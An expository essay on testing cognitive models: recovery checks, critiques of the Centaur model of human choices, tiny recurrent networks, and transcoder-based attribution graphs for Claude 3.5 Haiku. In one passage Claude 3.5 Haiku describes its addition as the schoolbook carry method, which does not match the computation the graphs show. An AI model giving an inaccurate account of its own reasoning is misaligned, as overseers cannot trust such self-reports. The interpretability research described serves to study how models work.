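Modellers have standard checks against reading too much into a fitted parameter. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe two that rely on simulated players. Parameter recovery tests whether the fitting procedure can find a known parameter:

1. Choose parameter values, such as a w of 0.4.
2. Simulate a player with those values.
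3. Fit the model to the simulated choices.
4. Repeat for many values, and compare the estimates with the true ones.

Model recovery does the same for whole models. The researcher simulates players from every candidate model, fits every candidate to every simulated player, and counts how often the model that produced the data fits best. The results form a "confusion matrix", which gives the probability that each model fits best when a given model produced the data.

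Wilson and Collins tried this with five models of a player choosing between two slot machines. When choices were noisy, data from the most complex model were attributed to it only 30% of the time, while data from the simplest, which chose at random with a fixed bias, were always attributed correctly. But an attribution to the simplest model was weak evidence, because noisy data from the other models were often attributed to it too. With equal prior odds for all five, such an attribution had only a 54% probability of being correct, compared with 97% for an attribution to the most complex model.

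Such simulations can catch serious mistakes. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare simulated purely model-free players in a version of the task where one screen always gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. These players showed the supposed sign of planning because they had learned to favour the first choice that usually led to the better screen, and they mostly stuck with it. Rounds with a reward after a common transition, or no reward after a rare one, were mostly rounds where they had made that choice, so repetition appeared to depend on the transition.

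But both recovery tests take their data from the candidate models, so they can't detect that the true mechanism is missing from the set. Imagine that recovery works perfectly for the three usual candidates, and that the hybrid always fits best when the player is a planner with a wrong map:

| What produced the choices | Model-free fits best | Model-based fits best | Hybrid fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
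| Model-free learner | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model-based learner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hybrid learner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planner with a wrong map | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who hasn't thought of the last row sees a flawless matrix and concludes that every player best fitted by the hybrid is a hybrid. If all four kinds of player are equally common, that conclusion is wrong half the time. The likelihood ratio between the hybrid and the planner with a wrong map is 1, and more rounds or more players of the same kind won't change it. The mechanism is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one candidate.

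Parameter recovery has the same limitation. It can show that the procedure finds a w of 0.4 in a simulated hybrid, but not that a person with a fitted w of 0.4 has anything corresponding to w. Wilson and Collins acknowledge both limits, calling successful parameter recovery a best-case scenario and pointing out that model comparison only ranks the models someone thought to include.

They also recommend simulating the winning model with its fitted parameters and checking whether it behaves like the people. Their example, from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, is a task in which the better of two options periodically becomes the worse one. A model that repeats its past choices fitted a simulated learner better than one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so when simulated it never responds to the reversal. This check compares a model directly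 with the data, so it can reveal that all the candidates are wrong.

How much a comparison between the hybrid and people reveals depends on which features of the behaviour the researcher compares. The hybrid can reproduce the effects of the previous round's payment and transition because it was designed to explain them. When Feher da Silva and Hare looked at the effects of the previous four rounds in their story versions of the task, the best-fitting hybrid's predictions differed substantially from what people did. This is evidence that the hybrid was missing something, but it doesn't identify what. Researchers can add candidates one at a time, as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues did, or fit a neural network flexible enough to capture patterns that nobody has proposed and then try to work out what it has learned.

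## Centaur and tiny networks trained to predict human choices

A flexible neural network can learn to predict people's choices without anyone first proposing how people make them. One such network, Centaur, has about 70 billion parameters and covers 160 psychology experiments. Some other networks have fewer than a hundred parameters and predict one animal's choices on one task.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. They rewrote the records of the 160 experiments as text that included the instructions, what each participant saw and how they responded. The collection, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama on Psych-101 with a form of LoRA. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so the training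 targeted predicting choices rather than the text of the instructions.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p over all responses, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's response. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialised models from psychology, such as the hybrid model of the two-stage task.

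| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-stage task with a new story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training on two or on more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than the other models' uncertainty did, even though Centaur was not trained on response times.

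The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit such models to each participant, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in an experiment. Centaur reads a participant's earlier choices in its prompt, so it can adjust to someone who learns slowly or favours one key, but a hybrid model with a shared learning rate can't.

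### What Binz and colleagues claimed

Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a foundation model of human cognition, but describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version softened this claim.

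The published claim is mainly about outputs. Binz and colleagues reasonably suggest examining Centaur's internal states for hypotheses about how people process information, which experiments on people could then test. However, they also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal states "more aligned with human neural activity", and readers could easily take this as evidence of a shared mechanism.

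The main brain data came from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-stage task while in a scanner. For each person and brain region, Binz and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a held-out part of the session. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

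In the two-stage task, predictions were strongest for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. Any model that can predict which key a person is about to press should help to predict activity in that region, whatever steps it uses. Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama in areas linked to reward, but a regression on a large set of activations may pick up useful information even if the brain arrives at that information differently.

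In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results require Centaur's training. They gave other language models a description of the two-stage task but did not fine-tune them on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and models without task-specific training also aligned closely with brain activity. If models trained so differently can get these results, the results are weak evidence that Centaur in particular works as people do.

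### Taking away the instructions

Removing information that a task requires can show what a model relies on. If the model still does well, its score must depend partly on something else. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran this test on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
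|---|---|
| The record of play, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record of play, with a false instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of keys the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the true instructions than in any of these conditions, so it uses the surrounding text. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

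The first two conditions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In one task, participants decided whether to plant trees, and the record contains lines such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree." A reader could work out most of the task from such lines. The false instruction also conflicts with the record, in which the participant doesn't always press J. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, so it should give little weight to a rule the participant doesn't follow.

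The third condition is more telling, since a bare list of keys says nothing about trees or points. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this gives a probability of 0.8 to a repeat and 0.2 to a switch, and its average score is

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50

That is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56, although the program has no access to the task at all. (The two figures come from different data, so the comparison only shows how much a simple habit can be worth.)

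Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such sequential dependencies. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models when given no task, but did worse than specialised models on other tasks without the history of choices. One of Binz and colleagues' own checks fits this explanation. When they asked Centaur to predict each response in two experiments without the person's earlier responses, it only matched the specialised models.

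People do repeat their choices, so a model can legitimately use repetition to predict them. But a score that comes largely from predicting repetition reveals little about how people weigh a tree's leafiness against its branchiness. Centaur would be nearly as likely to fit better than the specialised models if it handled the task differently from people as if it handled it the same way.

Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science reports in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that it asked them about Liu and Ding's study and got no response before publication. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its context intact.

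### Predicting a player and playing the game

When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its prompt contains all of that person's choices so far. After a wrong prediction, the next prompt still shows what the person actually did. A harder test is to let Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices and their results to the prompt.

Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on three tasks. In the "horizon task", players choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices left. Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six left, because players can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-stage task, its simulated players ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as human players did.

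Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur play, with less encouraging results. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the probabilities swapped. People usually switch machines within several rounds of a swap. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the second machine. In some of the 32 runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Unmodified Llama shifted more clearly, even though it predicted human choices less accurately.

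The repeating model from Palminteri and colleagues had the same problem: it fitted a learner's choices well but never responded to a reversal when simulated. Centaur may have learned from fine-tuning on people's choices that the next choice usually resembles the last one. That helps it predict a real person's next choice from their last one, but when it is simulated on its own choices, it can keep repeating whatever it chose early on.

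Namazova and colleagues reached a conclusion about the horizon task that conflicts with Binz and colleagues'. In their tests, Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, or people's gradual improvement over the six choices. The two groups measured different things, and a player can earn a normal total even if its good choices are distributed differently from people's. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did, and it made many more errors than people when it played.

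The learner in the reversal task was also simulated. Namazova and colleagues had generated its choices with a simple reinforcement-learning formula, and Centaur still predicted them better than Llama did. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour, based on a game in which it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. Its success with the simulated learner suggests that this failure is not general, and that a good fit doesn't show that the predicted system is human, let alone that Centaur works like a human.

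### A model without human limits

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Binz and colleagues never tested Centaur severely, that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that it would explain nothing about people even if it behaved like a person. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Bowers had already called for such tests of networks that recognize objects, as Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts.

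O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, describes two of the tests run by Bowers and colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. The memory result is strong evidence against a shared mechanism for short-term memory. A system with a human memory limit would almost certainly fail to recall 256 digits, but a transformer can do it easily because its attention heads can access every digit in the prompt.

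Orr and colleagues add that a theory of cognition should rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn to predict such people if they existed. This means that Centaur's fit depends much on its training data and little on any assumption about how people think, though that doesn't make its predictions wrong. Bowers and colleagues' third objection applies mainly to Centaur as an explanation, and Centaur may still help researchers find one.

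### Finding what a simple theory missed

Binz and colleagues give an example of this more modest use. In an experiment on consumer choice, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated each product positively. The experts differed in how often they were right. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a possible rule from the participants' choices: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the best expert.

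They measured the rule's fit with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to all the observed choices, and k is the number of parameters adjusted to fit them. A lower AIC is better, and the 2k term penalizes extra parameters. The rule beat the three strategies from the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

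To close the gap, they used a method called scientific regret minimization:

1. Find the responses that a flexible model predicts well and the simple theory predicts badly.
2. Look for something these responses have in common.
3. Revise the theory to account for it.
4. Compare the revised theory with people's choices.

In the responses that Binz and colleagues inspected, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a better expert liked it. Suppose the best expert likes only product A, the next two like only product B, and the fourth likes both. The rule chooses B by three ratings to two, but some people choose A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a blend of two scores. One counts all ratings equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A parameter σ sets the second score's share of the blend. The revised theory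 had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

Centaur was used here to separate predictable choices from noise. When a simple theory fails to predict a choice, the person may have had a reason or may have pressed a key at random. If Centaur predicts the choice, there is probably a pattern to find. The evidence for the revised theory is its fit to people's choices, so that evidence doesn't depend on whether Centaur's internal steps resemble human ones. If Centaur had flagged choices because of a habit of repeating keys, the theorists might have wasted time looking for a pattern in the ratings, but a revision based on that false lead would probably not have improved the fit. The revision needs testing on new people, because the choices that suggested it were also used to score it.

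Even a successful revision may leave the mechanism open. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings, but the blend of heuristics is itself a weighted sum. If σ is 0.9, the first expert's weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and the others' are 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. Product A then scores about 1.21 and product B about 1.09. Someone who added up the ratings with these weights would make the same choices as someone who blended the two heuristics, so the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is 1. The weighted-sum strategy that lost the comparison had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so its poor fit is evidence against those weights, not against adding up weighted ratings in general.

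### Networks with one to four units

Centaur is too large for anyone to read its strategy from its weights. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead fitted networks small enough to draw. A recurrent network carries one number per unit from each step of a sequence to the next. Here, each step is a round of a learning task. The network receives the last choice, where it led and whether it was rewarded, then updates its units and outputs a probability for each option.

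Each tiny network was fitted to a single animal or person and tested on rounds held out from training. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a typical cognitive model, so a fair comparison required held-out data. Across six tasks, the networks predicted choices better than cognitive models that carried the same number of variables from round to round. For monkeys, rats and mice, one to four units were usually enough, and larger networks did no better.

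Human data were harder to use, because each person had played only 150 to 200 rounds and the networks needed at least 500. Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's data, then used distillation to train a small one for each person. The best small networks had 5 to 20 units. Each small network is a surrogate for the large one, which is a surrogate for the person, so a strategy found in the small network could have come from other participants' data.

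Ji-An and colleagues interpreted a one-unit network that chooses between options A and B by plotting its current preference against the change in that preference after each kind of round. They measured preference as the log-odds of choosing A over B, which are zero when the network is indifferent. A model-free learner that chooses A and gets no reward moves towards indifference. A Bayesian learner that assumes one option is always better treats the same result as if B had been rewarded, so it moves towards B. The network fitted to one monkey's choices moved towards indifference, as a model-free learner would.

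The plots also revealed patterns that none of the usual models contained:

- The monkey's learning rate varied with the strength of its current preference.
- In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero.
- In networks fitted to rats on a two-stage task, a reward after a rare transition pushed the preference towards indifference.

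Ji-An and colleagues checked the second pattern by adding it to an ordinary model-free model. The new model did better than versions in which values drifted to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. The network was only the source of the idea. The support for it comes from a comparison with the original's behaviour, as it does for the idea about the experts that came from Centaur.

### Whether a readable network is more faithful

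An interpretable network is easier to describe correctly, but interpretability doesn't make it more like the animal. Ji-An and colleagues fitted tiny networks to simulated learners and found that the networks predicted choices about as well as the models that had generated the data. This goes further than parameter recovery for a single model, because one type of network could imitate several kinds of learner. Because the networks are so flexible, a good fit is weak evidence about which kind of learner produced the choices, and the researcher has to judge that from the plots.

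If a network with one unit predicts as well as one with ten, a single number is probably enough to summarize how the animal's past affects its next choice. But the animal's brain may still store more than one number. Suppose one learner stores only a preference, which halves every round and then rises by 0.5 if A paid or falls by 0.5 if B paid. Another stores a value for each option and chooses according to A's value minus B's. Both values halve every round, and then the option that paid gains 0.5. Starting from zero, if A pays and then B pays, the first learner's preference goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. The second learner's values end at 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so the difference is also −0.25.

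The two learners behave identically after any sequence of rewards, so a one-unit network would fit both perfectly. Only an intervention could tell them apart. Erasing the stored value of B would change the second learner's preference from −0.25 to 0.25, but the first learner stores no value for B.

The rats' indifference after rare transitions is similarly ambiguous. A rat might dismiss a reward it reached by an unlikely route as a fluke. Or its model-free tendency to repeat the choice and its model-based tendency to switch might cancel out while its older preferences fade. The network describes the pattern, and animals with a stronger effect tended to perform better on the task, but neither fact shows which explanation is right.

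Plots of this kind can still rule out mechanisms that cruder measures do not. Ji-An and colleagues examined a larger network that had learned to earn rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a network was a model-based learner, partly from how often it repeated its choices, but the plot for this one looked much more like a Bayesian learner's. The match was imperfect because the network's change in preference after a given result varied slightly with what had happened in earlier rounds, whereas the Bayesian model's change depends only on the current preference and the result.

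## Transcoder replacement models: how they are built and tested

Researchers who have a language model's weights can easily make interventions that are rarely possible in an animal's brain. Knowing which activations to change is harder, since most have no obvious meaning. They therefore build a surrogate whose units are easier to label, use it to form a hypothesis about the steps the original model takes, and test the hypothesis by intervening on the original.

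### Why MLP layers are hard to read

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it. Researchers can see which tokens an attention head takes information from. An MLP layer computes its output using thousands of neurons, many of which activate on several unrelated concepts.

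One likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of changing one input depends on the others. A researcher might find that a Polish surname activates some later state in one text without learning whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

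In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tackled this problem with the transcoder, a wide network that stands in for one MLP layer:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original's MLP layer, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in z(x) is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly x activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training reduces the loss

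L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sum of the activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The original model supplies the inputs and target outputs for training, but the features are part of the surrogate. As in distillation, training rewards the surrogate for matching those outputs, regardless of the steps it uses to produce them.

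The features are often interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues found one in GPT-2 that responded most to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which occur in Polish and similar surnames. In a blind check on another model, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen features interpretable.

### From one layer to the whole model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer l's output is

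ŷ_l = Σ W_dec(k→l) a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to l

where a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W_dec(k→l) holds the decoder vectors from layer k to layer l. The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers and again penalizes active features.

Cross-layer transcoders help because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The result is easier to follow, but it may leave out steps that the original model performs.

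A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the surrogate's reconstruction. It keeps the original's attention heads and token embeddings (the numbers that initially represent each token). A small error in the first reconstruction means the next layer's features receive inputs unlike those in training, so errors can accumulate.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for an 18-layer research model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score. This is far better than chance, but a researcher who studied only the replacement model would often be explaining an answer that the original didn't give.

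### Error terms and frozen attention

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each token) and the factors by which it rescales its activations. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at these values, then add an error term to each reconstruction:

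e = y − ŷ

Here y is the original model's MLP output on that prompt. Since ŷ + e = y, the local replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, likewise explains that the error terms account for whatever the transcoders miss.

This match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. Suppose an MLP output is 10. A good transcoder gives 9, so its error term is 1. A useless one gives −40, so its error term is 50. Both totals are 10, so the match is equally likely with either transcoder (a likelihood ratio of 1). Now suppose an intervention raises the original's output to 14 while both error terms stay fixed. If the good transcoder's reconstruction rises to 13, its total is 14, which is still correct. If the useless one still gives −40, its total remains 10, which is now wrong.

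| Stage | From the original | From the surrogate | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Training inputs and target outputs | Features | Approximate, layer by layer |
| Replacement model | Embeddings and attention | All MLP outputs | Same next token on half of the harder cases |
| Local replacement model | Embeddings, fixed attention patterns and rescaling factors | Features, with error terms to make up the difference | Exact on one prompt, by construction |

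### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the decoder vectors of s line up with the encoder vector of t, including any route through the original's attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It then contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. If other features contribute 0.6 and error terms 0.4, the total is 3, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The contributions can be added this way because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed.

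A full graph can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with similar roles by hand. The labels and groups are therefore human judgements about the surrogate, and the researchers report that they initially mislabelled even some arithmetic features.

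Error terms have no incoming links, so tracing stops at them. Two scores measure how much of a graph errors take up. The completeness score is the average share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. If a path has three links and errors supply 20% of the input at each, the completeness score is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

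Fixing the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is why the attention heads selected that earlier word.

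### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorized a link from Dallas to Austin.

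The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin". At this point, both routes were hypotheses drawn from the surrogate.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. To inhibit a group of features, they changed the model's MLP outputs as if those features had negative activations. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

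Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model output something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

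Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", so losing that answer is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. "Sacramento" is a much more specific prediction. If the features had nothing to do with how the original represents states, changing them would be unlikely to produce the new state's capital.

The result doesn't show how much the usual answer depends on the "Texas" step. The original model could rely mainly on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin and still have a working route from states to capitals, which a strong "California" signal would activate. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and the shortcut coexist, a conclusion that fits both the graph and the interventions.

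### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic makes features easier to check because researchers can run every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

The graph had several parallel routes that together produced the answer, 95. One approximated the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another determined its last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for that pair, which promoted sums ending in 5. A third route worked at intermediate precision.

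The feature for the pair 6 and 9 acts like an entry in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If f(a, b) is that input, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive inputs for both terms on the left, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, so the feature could be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect a sum in one step. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this limit to the architecture that the original and the transcoder share, so the limit also rules out some rival accounts of the original.

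The interventions set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. One explanation is that the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the particular wrong digits. If each intervention produced one of the nine wrong last digits at random, at least one of the two predictions would be correct about 21% of the time. But both answers stayed in the nineties and had the wrong last digit, which supports separate routes for size and last digit even if the explanation of the particular wrong digits is mistaken.

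Lindsey and colleagues found that the same pair feature was active in academic citations. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to supply the year. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the last digit again comes from adding 6 and 9. When they replaced the pair feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the addition-table step than the 98 was, because they changed the pair itself and the last digit changed as predicted.

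When asked how it adds, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a different account, replying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer to that version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before. The description matches the schoolbook method, which presumably appeared in many of the model's training texts, and isn't a reliable report of the model's own steps.

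### How well the replacement matches the original inside

The cases above are examples that worked, but Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more broadly, starting with reconstruction error. In the largest run on the 18-layer model, the normalized error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features and 235 active per token, it was 21.7%. The 50% match on next tokens was measured on the 18-layer model, not Haiku, where the reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

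Another check tested how well the graph predicts the effects of features on one another. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predicted influence was 0.72, so the graph gives a fairly good idea of which effects are large. However, the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some of the agreement was probably automatic, for a reason explained below.

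Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same small changes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the changes diverged more in size than in direction. They suspect that the fixed rescaling factors are partly responsible, because only the original can adjust its scaling after a change.

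Larger transcoders reconstructed the original's activations better but didn't fix this, and the largest responded to changes slightly less faithfully. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism, even within one family of surrogates.

### Why effects on the original's output count for more

The way researchers set up a test guarantees some intervention results. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B. To inhibit A in the original model, researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold them fixed there. If B takes its input at the end of that range, the change in B follows from the decoder vectors, the encoder vector and the fixed attention patterns. The graph used the same numbers to calculate the link from A to B, so the result has to agree with the graph. This agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't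 evidence for the graph's mechanism, even though the experiment took place in the original model.

The effects on C and on the word are different because they depend on how the original model's later layers respond. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important form of validation. An output such as "Sacramento" can also be identified without relying on labels for the surrogate's features.

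Training and error terms are both designed to make the surrogate's outputs match the original's, but the transcoder was not trained to make the original answer "Sacramento" on a prompt about Dallas. A surrogate whose internal steps were unrelated to the original's would be unlikely to identify a change to the original that produces that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues measured a success rate for one of their tests rather than giving a single example. They had found features at the end of a poem's first line that seemed to represent candidate words for the end of the second. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the new second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that such features can steer the original model, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems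 they examined.

Researchers often have to push features to negative values, or well above their normal activation, to change the original model's answer. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the swap took effect only at about four times the normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues think that the features capture only part of each mechanism, and that a larger change has to make up for the rest. But a very strong signal might produce the expected answer through a route that the original model seldom uses.

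The tests were coarse as well. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and they tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They held the original model's attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not detect any effect that works by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are not a representative sample of the model's behaviour.

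### Fidelity in newer replacement models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now run similar studies on open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Several 2026 projects report how well such surrogates fit. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) trains cross-layer transcoders that share a fixed number of active features among all the layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer to study how models store and retrieve facts about users. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) models only the difference between a language model and a version trained to reason at length.

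| Source | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27% of variance in MLP outputs unexplained |
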